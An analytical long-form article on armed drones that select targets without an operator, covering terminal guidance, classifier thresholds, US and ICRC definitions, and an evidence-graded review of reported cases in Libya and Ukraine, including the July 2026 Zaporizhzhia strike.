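# Drones that kill without an operator's decision: responsibility, public blame and residual risk

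## How a drone strike is decided and what onboard software takes over

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon or, like the cheap one-way models now common in Ukraine, is itself the weapon. For most of the history of armed drones, a remote operator has chosen what they strike. The operator flies the drone over a radio or cable link, watches its camera feed and can order or stop an attack. Such a drone is called remotely piloted. In Russia's war against Ukraine, drones of all kinds now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

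Software has begun to take over parts of the operator's work. On many drones, it steers the last stretch of flight onto a target the operator has picked. On some, it also picks the target. These drones are autonomous weapons, meaning that once activated, they select and attack targets without further human intervention. A Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 reportedly did this. Most of the moral and legal argument about autonomous weapons concerns the kill decision, which is the choice of whether to attack a particular target at a particular moment.

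### A strike flown by hand

A small first-person-view drone might be sent to hit a truck on a road a few kilometres behind the front. Its operator steers it using live video from a camera in its nose. CSIS counts three to six people for one such drone hitting one target: the operator, a sensor operator who watches the sensor feeds and looks for signs of jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

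The operator flies the drone to the area and searches the road. When a vehicle appears, he has to identify it from a grainy picture that may reach him two or three seconds late. Then somebody has to judge whether the crew may lawfully attack it, which depends on what the vehicle is doing there and who is near it. The commander is often better placed to know this than the operator because he receives other units' reports. If the vehicle is a lawful target, the crew still has to choose when to strike, because the vehicle may be passing a row of houses for the next half minute. The commander orders the attack, and the operator dives the drone at the vehicle or aborts and turns away. After a strike, the crew assesses the result, usually through another drone's camera because the strike destroyed its own, and decides whether to send a second drone.

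The crew does not include a lawyer. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to make legal advisers available to commanders, and when a headquarters plans a strike over days, an adviser can examine the particular target. When the target is a truck that will be gone in two minutes, lawyers do most of their work earlier, in the review of the weapon and in the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when soldiers may use force).

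The operator does not always make the choice himself. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) cites an operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, who said he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages, written by people he does not know, that describes the target and the mission minute by minute. His strike is still a human decision, but several people make it, most of them before take-off.

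The judgment in the middle of the sequence is subject to the law of armed conflict, the international rules on conduct in war. An Outlook India (2026) explainer on autonomous weapons summarises three duties that this law places on those who plan and carry out an attack.

Distinction requires the crew to direct attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians. The crew may strike a truck bringing shells to a battery, but not the same model of truck bringing flour to a bakery. Proportionality forbids an attack when the crew expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If a lone supply truck has stopped beside a full bus, destroying the truck does not justify killing the passengers. Precaution requires the crew to do what it feasibly can to spare civilians. If the truck will leave the village in a minute and the crew can wait, it should wait.

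Only distinction can depend mostly on the truck itself, and even then what the truck carries matters more than its shape. Proportionality and precaution depend on the road, the bus and the village.

### Terminal guidance

The same crew might instead fly a drone with terminal guidance, software that steers it onto a target the operator has already chosen. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. The search, the identification and the legal judgment stay the same, and only the attack itself changes. In the system that The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, demonstrated to CSIS, the operator brings a moving truck into a zoomed part of the picture and flips one switch. A red square appears around the truck. From then on, one algorithm tracks the truck from image to image while another flies the drone.

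The Fourth Law hands control to onboard software for the final 500 metres, according to Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025). Onboard computers in some long-range drones also switch from manual guidance to autonomous control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), which cites Ukraine's defence ministry.

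Terminal guidance can leave the operator unable to call off an attack in the last seconds before impact. People on both sides of the debate usually treat it as harmless to human control because a person has chosen the target, which is nearly right. On another widely used Ukrainian system, the operator can still adjust the drone's course slightly after lock-on, but only while the link works, and the software exists for cases where it doesn't. At 100 kilometres an hour, a plausible speed for a drone that has to catch a vehicle, the drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If jamming has cut the link and the bus pulls up beside the truck in the tenth second, nobody can abort the attack.

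### When software selects the target

An autonomous strike differs from the start because nobody has seen the truck when the drone is launched. A commander chooses a stretch of road and perhaps a period of time. The crew loads a description of what to attack and launches the drone, possibly without a communications link to it.

The onboard camera produces a stream of images, and a classifier, a program trained on many labelled pictures, assigns the objects in each image to categories. The classifier works through three steps that CSIS describes as automatic target recognition: detecting that something is there, classifying it, and tracking it as it moves. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of armed conflict, uses the term "target profile" for the pattern of sensor data that counts as a target. According to Outlook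 India's account of the ICRC's position, this pattern may consist of heat, movement, shape or speed. For a drone with an ordinary camera, the profile is in effect what a target, such as a truck, looks like.

A classifier typically gives each label a score, and someone has to set the confidence threshold, which is the score at which the drone attacks. If the threshold is 0.9, the drone attacks an object that scores 0.93 as a military truck but flies past one that scores 0.87. This comparison is all that replaces the discussion between the operator and the commander. With a higher threshold, the drone passes over more real targets, while with a lower one it attacks more objects that only resemble them. How often it makes that second mistake also depends on how many harmless trucks use the road.

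A score of 0.93 measures how well the image fits an object category the software was trained to recognize, not the probability that the attack is lawful. One Ukrainian targeting kit in CSIS's study can identify infantry, trucks and tanks, and also minivans and civilian automobiles. There is a military reason to identify civilian cars, since soldiers travel in them, but the label does not show whether a particular car holds soldiers or a family. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, published by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman says that such a system compares camera images with stored examples and does not "understand" the situation as an operator does.

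People have still chosen the area, the period, the profile and the threshold, but nobody has chosen to strike this particular truck at this moment, with whatever happens to be beside it. Commanders of American warships with the Aegis air-defence system have long worked in a similar way, selecting a program in advance and leaving the individual intercepts to the system (Michael Carey, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, 2026).

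| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Operator and sensor operator | Operator and sensor operator | Software, in an area people set |
| Identify | Operator | Operator, sometimes with software cues | Software, by target profile |
| Judge lawfulness | Commander and operator | Commander and operator | People, before launch, for a class of targets |
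| Choose the moment | Commander and operator | Operator, at lock-on | Software |
| Attack or abort | Commander orders, operator acts | Operator until lock-on, then software | Software; an operator can veto only if there is a working link |
| Assess the result | Crew | Crew | People, if they have any view of the place |

A program performs some version of the search, identification, timing and attack, while people still assess the result. The row on lawfulness differs from the others because a classifier of this kind does not make the legal judgment. People therefore make it earlier, and about something more general than the individual strike.

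### Why armies hand over these steps

Onboard software takes over mainly because radio links are unreliable. According to CSIS, most drones crash or drift away when jamming, terrain or distance breaks their link to the operator. CSIS also reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover 200 to 300 metres, and use heavier equipment to disrupt much larger areas. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, as commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Ukraine's own jamming frequently interferes with its drones. Buildings can also block the signal. The link's delay of two to three seconds is enough on its own to make a fast vehicle very hard to hit under manual control.

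Terminal guidance solves the problems of jamming and delay if the operator can lock on from beyond the range of a portable jammer. Letting software select the target becomes attractive when the link fails long before any target comes into view, or when the army wants no link at all. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* points out that a drone that transmits nothing doesn't reveal its operator's position. Alternatively, the operator can stay in control through a fibre-optic cable that unreels behind the drone and can't be jammed. Russia was the first to use such cables on a large scale. The drone can fly only as far as the cable reaches. Jamming is therefore a strong argument for terminal guidance but a weaker one for autonomous target selection at short range, where a cable will often be enough.

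Ukraine also has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and its officials told CSIS that they want machines to replace people in direct combat wherever possible. Each small drone needs three to six people, a heavy demand on an outnumbered army. Flying by hand also takes long practice, while soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in half an hour to a day. Carey, at the Lieber Institute, adds that human approval of each attack requires a link to the drone, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, but operators in Ukraine report more engagements than they can meaningfully review. He argues that an approval that takes a second or two amounts to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". He therefore wants to move human judgment to an earlier stage, but he does not pursue the option of attacking less often, which his argument supports equally well.

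The last reason is speed. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. In the new version, it warns that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The argument is strongest in air defence. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports that in a trial that Ukraine's defence minister announced, an interceptor drone shot down a Russian attack drone with 95 percent of the engagement automated. An incoming missile leaves even less time. The argument is weaker for a target such as a supply truck on a road, because the crew usually has minutes to act.

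The size of the software's benefit is less certain than the advertising suggests. CSIS, relying on interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, puts the success rate of strikes at 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. But the operators it interviewed put the rate at 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots flying by hand. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports similar figures from an unnamed Ukrainian official, who in 2024 put the rate at 30 to 50 percent for manual drones and predicted 80 percent for guided ones.

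The Fourth Law's claims for its module vary. Tech.eu reported two to five times as many successful missions for 10 to 20 percent more money. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* reports the chief executive's claim of two to four times as many for 10 percent more, on a drone that sells for $448 complete. If the module adds 10 percent, it accounts for about $41 of that price. The module alone costs $50 to $100 according to CSIS and from $150 according to Hindustan Times. The figures may differ because the module replaces the drone's own camera, or because they are for different dates and versions.

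These claims come from makers and users, without trial data. The multiplier cannot hold for everybody, since an operator who already hits half the time cannot improve fivefold. Success is also loosely defined, since the guided drones in the CSIS study generally struck within a "reasonable radius" of the aiming point. The claim that terminal guidance helps a novice under jamming seems well supported, but the exact multiplier does not. A hit rate also measures only how often drones reach the chosen object, regardless of what that object was.

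Ukraine has since run its own test, which its Ministry of Defence and the state's defence-technology cluster Brave1 described in a September 2026 statement, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on from at least 500 metres away and hit the vehicle with the pilot's hands off the controls. Companies needed two hits to pass, and six of them did. The test is useful but lenient, because a system that hit the target half the time would have a 50% chance of passing. The ministry describes one vehicle as the target and mentions no decoys or civilian traffic, so the test measured steering and hardly measured the ability to tell targets apart.

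In the same statement, the ministry says that successful AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold since the beginning of the year, without giving the starting number, and that a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike. That is plainly true for terminal guidance but less clear for the Hornet, an American-made munition. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who says Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in three months, most with AI guidance and targeting. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes an analyst who describes crews launching hundreds of Hornets "towards a rough target area" over 100 miles away, with AI directing them onto military targets as they find them. A human has certainly decided to carry out a strike in these cases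 but may not have chosen the target, and the ministry's claim would be true either way.

### Where the definitions draw the line

The most common terms for this difference refer to a loop. A human in the loop approves each attack, a human on the loop can veto an attack that the system would otherwise carry out, and a human out of the loop does neither. The terms are convenient, but sources apply them inconsistently. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* classifies weapons the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous as having a human in the loop, whereas an encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), classifies them as having a human on the loop.

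The entry also gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector. It classes the commander as out of the loop, even though he can switch the gun off, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself and acts faster than he can follow. The difference between "on" and "out of" the loop is one of degree, and an operator's position can change in flight, since he loses his veto if the link to the drone fails.

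American policy does not use the phrase. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

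A weapon is semi-autonomous, by contrast, if its users intend it to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive explicitly includes terminal guidance in this category. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* stressed that the previous version didn't either. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons, but not semi-autonomous ones, also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding.

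The ICRC uses similar wording, defining an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. According to Hindustan Times, the ICRC explains that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

Both definitions concern what a weapon does in use, and its hardware does little to determine whether it meets them. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator had to approve each engagement. Just Security concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because someone has chosen to let it operate that way.

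In a hard case from the same article, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the question is whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks in the area.

At launch, the swarm is semi-autonomous under the American directive, which gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a specific target group. Under the ICRC's definition, it may already count as autonomous, because the brigade chose the formation but software will determine which drone hits which tank and when. The definition as reported makes no exception for groups.

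Once the tanks have scattered, the drones clearly count as autonomous under the ICRC's definition, because no person knows which tanks they will find, or where. Just Security considers the answer under the US directive uncertain, but the directive's glossary leaves less doubt. It states that a type of target, "such as a particular model of tank", is not a specific target group. A drone that recognises tanks by their appearance cannot tell a tank from the original formation from one that was already in the wood. If both armies use Soviet designs, it cannot tell an enemy tank from one of its own side's either. If somebody had tracked each tank from the air as the formation broke up, the original selection would still cover them, but without that tracking the software selects the targets.

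A commander might reply that he intended the swarm to attack only the formation, and the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does refer to intention. But under the directive, a system that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end it or obtain further input from an operator. With the link jammed, the system can only end the engagement. So if the drones keep searching, either the swarm has failed to work as the policy requires, or the commander intended that search from the start. In the second case, he launched an autonomous weapon, which should have gone through the senior review.

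## Reported cases of drones that chose their own targets

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it does in use, which is hard to establish once it has exploded. Hindustan Times points out that a drone with terminal guidance and one that picks its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer. The differences are the software and whether a person chose the final target, and nobody can see either from the ground.

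Most public discussion is about four cases, one from Libya and three from Ukraine. Reports on them often don't separate the claim that software selected the target from the claim that somebody died as a result. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and it is doubtful in the best-documented case.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and destroys itself when it attacks. In 2021, the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya listed it among the weapons that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used in 2020 against the retreating troops of rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel classed it as a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that its users had programmed such weapons to attack without a data link to an operator. STM disputed this and said that an operator has to order the attack.

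The panel made a claim about how people had set the drones up, but it did not identify a target that a Kargu-2 had picked by itself or a person who had died in such an attack. A drone that can attack without a data link to its operator can also attack with one, and a soldier under attack cannot tell the difference. The report is some evidence that a drone with an autonomous mode reached the battlefield, although STM has denied even that. It is very weak evidence that a drone in that mode killed anybody.

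### A ten-drone test near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* summarises his account. A Ukrainian unit programmed ten quadcopters to fly three to five kilometres towards the front, which took about ten minutes. The drones then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. People set the direction, the distance and the point at which the search began. After that they had no link and no video, and Kokhanovskyy said that anything the drones found in the area would die.

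The unit later sent piloted drones to look at the area. The victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Nobody had recorded the attacks, so the unit inferred from what lay on the ground that its drones had killed the men. Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but did not oversee the test himself. *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, from the Ukrainian broadcaster Channel 24, adds that nobody has published video or other proof.

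Tom's Hardware calls the interview the most compelling evidence yet that an AI has killed people at its sole discretion. That may be true, but mainly because the other evidence is so weak. The account comes second-hand from one man who sells this kind of technology. The test took place during a Ukrainian counterattack, when artillery or an ordinary piloted drone could have killed the same soldiers. A flight over the area afterwards would not have shown the difference, though pictures taken just before the launch might have. The reported result of "a couple of soldiers, one truck" also leaves most of the ten drones unaccounted for.

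Kokhanovskyy seems unlikely to have invented the story, because he told it at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy and it described something his own government forbids. The test probably happened, but it is less certain that it killed anyone. Later writers have dropped this distinction. For example, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, presents the deaths of at least two combatants as fact.

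Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack, and officially it fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without a person. Major Danylo Polozhukho, of a Ukrainian unmanned systems regiment, said his unit uses terminal guidance but no drones that select targets without an operator. His statement was about his own unit in 2026, so it doesn't contradict what Kokhanovskyy said about another unit in 2024. The prohibition may also be less strict than it sounds, since a former Ukrainian defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said the armed forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

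### The V2U

Ukraine's military intelligence service, HUR, took apart captured examples of the V2U, a Russian one-way attack drone, and published the results in 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) describes the main component as a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia. Nvidia sells it to students and developers from $249, and it is powerful enough to run image recognition in flight. The V2U also has a downward-facing laser sensor that may help it follow the terrain. Russian units reportedly launch the drone in groups of two to about six.

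HUR says that the V2U can search for and select targets by itself. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* supports this with evidence that intercepted drones lacked the communication components an operator would need to control them. It also cites their behaviour in combat, including independent target selection and coordination by visual markings on the drones. Even so, CSIS concludes only that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

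That caution is appropriate, because much of the case is inferred from components. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* explains that the camera and computer allow a drone to navigate by comparing the camera's view with images that its crew loaded before the flight. Whether the same equipment can also find targets depends on how well the recognition software was trained, which nobody can tell from the hardware. HUR also hedged some of its deductions. According to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, it wrote that the single satellite-navigation module "probably indicates" that Russia had given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming.

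In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, argued in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that drones with machine learning still needed an operator's guidance, for instance to identify a target, and generally some communication with the operator. A V2U without communication parts must be an exception on communication, but it could still rely on an operator's guidance, since a crew can specify a target before launch.

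Reports of people hurt by the V2U go back at least to September 2025. *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident database, refers to injuries from drone attacks on a market. CSIS writes that Russia continued to use the V2U despite civilian casualties. But the injuries alone don't show whether a drone's software mistook something in the market for a military target or a crew had entered the market as its destination.

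### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, about six Molniya drones flew into the city of Zaporizhzhia. The Molniya is a small, cheap fixed-wing aircraft made of plywood, which Russian crews normally fly by radio. The crews had launched these drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One exploded near people sheltering by an apartment building and fatally injured Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

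A New York Times investigation published on 24 August brought wide attention to the claim that software had chosen the target. Its sources were Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators. *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, sets out their reasoning point by point. The Insider, another Russian outlet, also summarised the investigation. Neither summary reports any response from Russia.

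Accounts differ on what the drone hit. On the day of the attack, the head of the regional administration said a drone had struck the grounds of the petrol station, killing two people and injuring nine, including an eight-year-old boy (Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*). OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), a machine-written summary, also reports that the drone struck the station. But according to Hindustan Times, the drone missed and hit the wall of an apartment building, and The Insider writes that it failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station.

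The later version is the more credible account of the drone that killed the three people, because it draws on weeks of investigation rather than a few hours. The earlier version gives a lower death toll because victims died of their injuries after the attack. The two versions may also describe different drones. Several Molniyas took part and some exploded, so one may have reached the station while another hit the wall.

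#### What the wreckage can prove

The drones had no antenna for a link to an operator, and Ukrainian monitoring picked up no radio signals from the group, so it is very unlikely that anybody was flying them by radio. These findings don't exclude control through a fibre-optic cable, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Russia was already testing a Molniya with one. But such a drone needs a spool and trails kilometres of glass fibre, and Meduza's list of findings includes neither.

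A drone without an operator does not necessarily select its own target. It may fly to fixed coordinates that people chose before launch and explode there, which also requires no antenna. The cameras and Jetson Orin computers inside the drones are a little more informative, since they let the drones analyse images in flight. Terrain pictures stored on the computer show that one purpose of this analysis was to keep the drone on its route.

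The strongest evidence is the code on the drone's computer, which was not encrypted. Specialists could therefore read which kinds of objects the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A drone that only flies to a point on the map does not need a program that recognises such objects. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister on electronic warfare, said the recognition software in these Molniyas is usually YOLOv5, a freely available program for detecting objects in pictures (NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026)). He also found the system visually very similar to the V2U's.

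People could read the code partly through luck. Around the same time, Ukrainian crews shot down a Molniya of this kind with a separate detonation circuit, which would destroy the drone if somebody opened its top cover. Its makers apparently hadn't thought to encrypt the computer, even though they had considered how to keep it out of Ukrainian hands.

Ukrainian officials said that the unencrypted computer came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but the wreckage that reporters saw and photographed came from two other drones, which had failed to detonate. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. It is reasonable to assume, though not established, that drones of the same type ran the same software. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were its own, but for what the code did, the public has to rely on specialists on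 one side of the war.

The code also shows the drone's capabilities, which isn't enough to prove the claim about what it did. A flight log recording which object the software had locked on to, and when, would nearly settle the matter, but Meduza's list doesn't include one.

The timing counts in favour of the Ukrainian account. Three days before the strike, Beskrestnov announced that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*), so nobody made up the idea afterwards to explain the deaths. He had earlier described a Molniya with a camera, a computer and no control antenna, however, as only potentially becoming fully autonomous in the near future. Analysts later concluded that drones with much the same hardware were already autonomous, and the code is the main published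 reason for believing that they were right to change their view.

#### How much the software chose

Even if the investigators are right, the software may have had less choice than the headlines suggest. Hindustan Times writes that the operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. According to Meduza and The Insider, they directed it to a particular petrol station, and the software then chose what to hit there, probably the propane tanks.

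If the target was the petrol station, people chose it and the software chose only the point of impact, which many would hesitate to call a machine's decision to attack. The drone fits the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon if the target was a tank, because the software then chose it from a category.

The drone was selecting targets in the full sense if it would have attacked the first match it saw, such as a similar tank in a factory yard a kilometre before the station. If its software began to search only above the station, people had already made most of the selection, and the software could choose only within a few dozen metres. The settings on the computer might show which reading is right. On the published evidence, the fairest description is that the software chose which object to attack at a place people had chosen.

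### Whether the choice of target caused the deaths

Three people died because a drone failed to clear a building in front of the tank its software had selected. The immediate cause was a steering failure, which could also have happened if a person had selected the tank. To blame the software's selection for the deaths, one would have to show that they would probably not have happened if a person had made the choice.

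A pre-programmed drone could easily have killed the same people. Russian planners could have entered the station's coordinates and launched a drone without image recognition. It would have flown over the same district, perhaps into the same wall, and would have been no more likely to avoid the people beside it.

A piloted drone might have killed them too. The station was well within the standard Molniya's declared range of up to 40 kilometres, and Russia was attacking petrol stations regularly that summer. The governor of Sumy region counted 13 such attacks there in June and called them systematic (Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 6, injure 70 across Ukraine over past day* (2026)). Ukrainian News' *Russia attacks gas stations in Sumy and Zaporizhzhia, major fires occur* reports that one of the drones that hit a station in the city of Sumy that month was a Molniya. UNITED24 Media's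 *Russian Drone Strike on Gas Station in Kherson Region Kills 1* (2026) reports that a strike on a station near Kherson on 5 June killed one person and injured seven. The comparison is imperfect because some of these drones may also have been autonomous. But people had decided to attack petrol stations, and such an attack in a city is likely to hurt civilians however the drone is guided.

The software's choice of target could have mattered by changing the drone's angle of approach. If the software aimed at a tank behind a building, and a person would have aimed at the pumps in the open, then the software's choice put the building in the drone's way. Checking this would require the flight path and a plan of the site.

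The missing link to an operator probably mattered more than the drone's selection of a target. An operator watching the video might have seen the wall in time and steered around it. The operator might also have seen the people and turned away, though where the drone had been sent makes this less likely. If the drone had been piloted by radio, Ukrainian jamming might have brought it down before it reached the city. Autonomous flight therefore plausibly contributed to the deaths by getting the drone there and by leaving nobody able to stop it. A pre-programmed drone that didn't select targets would have posed the same two problems.

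Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish the case from an ordinary miss. An artillery crew that aims at a fuel depot and hits a house has not selected its victims either. Only a case in which the software picked a person or an occupied vehicle and hit it would support the argument that autonomous weapons separate killing from human intention. The evidence for the Chasiv Yar test is much weaker than for Zaporizhzhia, but if Kokhanovskyy's account is right, it would be such a case, since the soldiers would have died because a program classed them as targets.

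### How strong the evidence is, and what "first" can mean

The table grades the two claims separately for each case.

| Case | Who makes the claim, and who disputes it | Software chose the target | That choice killed someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | UN panel; STM disputes it | Weak: describes how users programmed the weapon, not a particular attack | Very weak: no identified victim |
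| Test near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | One drone developer; Kyiv has not confirmed it | Moderate: a detailed account from a named source, but at second hand | Weak: inferred from a later flight over the area |
| V2U, from 2025 | HUR and CSIS; ISW sceptical about such drones in general | Moderate: captured hardware and reported behaviour | Weak: reported injuries, with no proof of how the drone came to strike there |
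| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Ukrainian investigators, through The New York Times; no Russian response in the summaries | Fairly strong: readable code and no operator link, but no published flight log | Weak: the deaths are certain, but the drone missed what it had selected |

Several of these cases have been called the first of their kind. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, made the most careful claim when she called Zaporizhzhia the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Her qualifications are all needed, because "civilian" and "Russian" exclude the soldiers near Chasiv Yar, "deaths" excludes the people whom the V2U reportedly injured, and "documented" allows for cases that nobody investigated. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), published the same day as the investigation, left out "civilian"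 and "documented" when it reported experts' belief that Russia had never before killed anyone with no human in the loop.

The claims for Chasiv Yar are broader. Tom's Hardware announced the first autonomous killings of humans. Small Wars Journal wrote that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal systems against human targets in combat. But the UN panel had publicly reported something very similar in 2021, though its evidence is open to question. HuffPost Greece also cites reports from 2023 that Ukrainian drones were finding and hitting vehicles without human help. Those reports mentioned no casualties, though military vehicles usually have people in them.

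Calling a case the "first" can only mean that it was the first to leave enough evidence for outsiders to examine. Earlier attacks may have gone undetected because these weapons leave so little evidence. A drone without a link to an operator sends back no video and leaves no operator's log, and a successful attack destroys its computer. Zaporizhzhia is well documented because drones from the campaign failed to explode and came down largely intact in a city that Ukraine controls. Outsiders may find nothing when the drones work properly or fall on the enemy's side of the front.

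For well over a century, landmines have killed people whom no person had chosen as targets, so "first" also cannot mean the first time a weapon did this.

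## What the operator contributes morally

Unlike a soldier who lays a mine, the operator of a piloted drone may watch one man for several minutes before deciding whether to kill him. When software makes the decision instead, the attack may lack four things an operator could bring to it: judgment of the context, the power to refuse or show mercy, a witness, and recognition of the victim as a person.

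Better software could supply some of what the operator contributes. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) repeats the ICRC's distinction between objections that rest on the limits of technology and ethical objections that would hold however capable the technology became. Most worries about context are of the first kind, so engineers may one day answer them. The argument about recognition is of the second kind and would apply even to software that never made a mistake.

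### The operator was already distant

Remote piloting had already taken operators out of face-to-face combat before software selected any targets, so nobody can blame autonomous weapons for that change. The remote operator doesn't share his victim's danger and rarely has to kill somebody to survive the next minute. In Ukraine he is safe only by comparison with the infantry, because he often works a few kilometres from the front and the enemy hunts for him.

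Drone operators can see the people they attack, even from a distance. "We see their faces. We see how they breathe," a Ukrainian operator with the codename Mayak told NBC News, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Putin Humiliated as His Troops Find a New Way to Surrender*. He could tell soldiers who trembled from soldiers who kept walking and smoking. An artillery crew firing at a map reference sees none of this, so small drones have restored some of the closeness that was lost when artillery made it possible to kill from far away.

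The moral loss from using an autonomous drone depends on what the army would otherwise have used. Replacing a piloted drone removes someone who would have seen the victim, but replacing a barrage of shells does not, because nobody would have seen him anyway.

### Judging a surrender

A soldier who clearly shows that he is surrendering, or who is too badly wounded to fight, is no longer a lawful target. The law requires the operator to spare him, so the operator needs good judgment here rather than mercy.

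Ukrainian drone operators have reportedly shown mercy to surrendering Russian soldiers many times. *Russian soldier took off his body armour, raised his hands*, from the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET, describes a soldier who waved, bowed repeatedly and finally removed his armour to convince the operator, who decided to let him surrender and used the drone to lead him to Ukrainian border guards. Another Russian put up a cardboard sign in a window reading "please take me prisoner, I want to live", according to Antena 3's *Va rog să mă luați prizonier, vreau să trăiesc*.

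Kyiv Post's *Left to Die, Russian Soldier Surrenders to Ukrainian UAV* describes a third man, who had been lying wounded for a month without food or water when Ukrainian special forces found him. Their drone brought him a bottle of water and a note, and he laid down his weapon and followed the drone. A Ukrainian aerial scout told the newspaper that an operator can "nod" or "shake" the camera to answer yes or no. UNN's *This winter, over 100 occupiers surrendered to Ukrainian drones* reports a claim by Fedorov, then defence minister, that more than 100 Russians surrendered this way in one winter.

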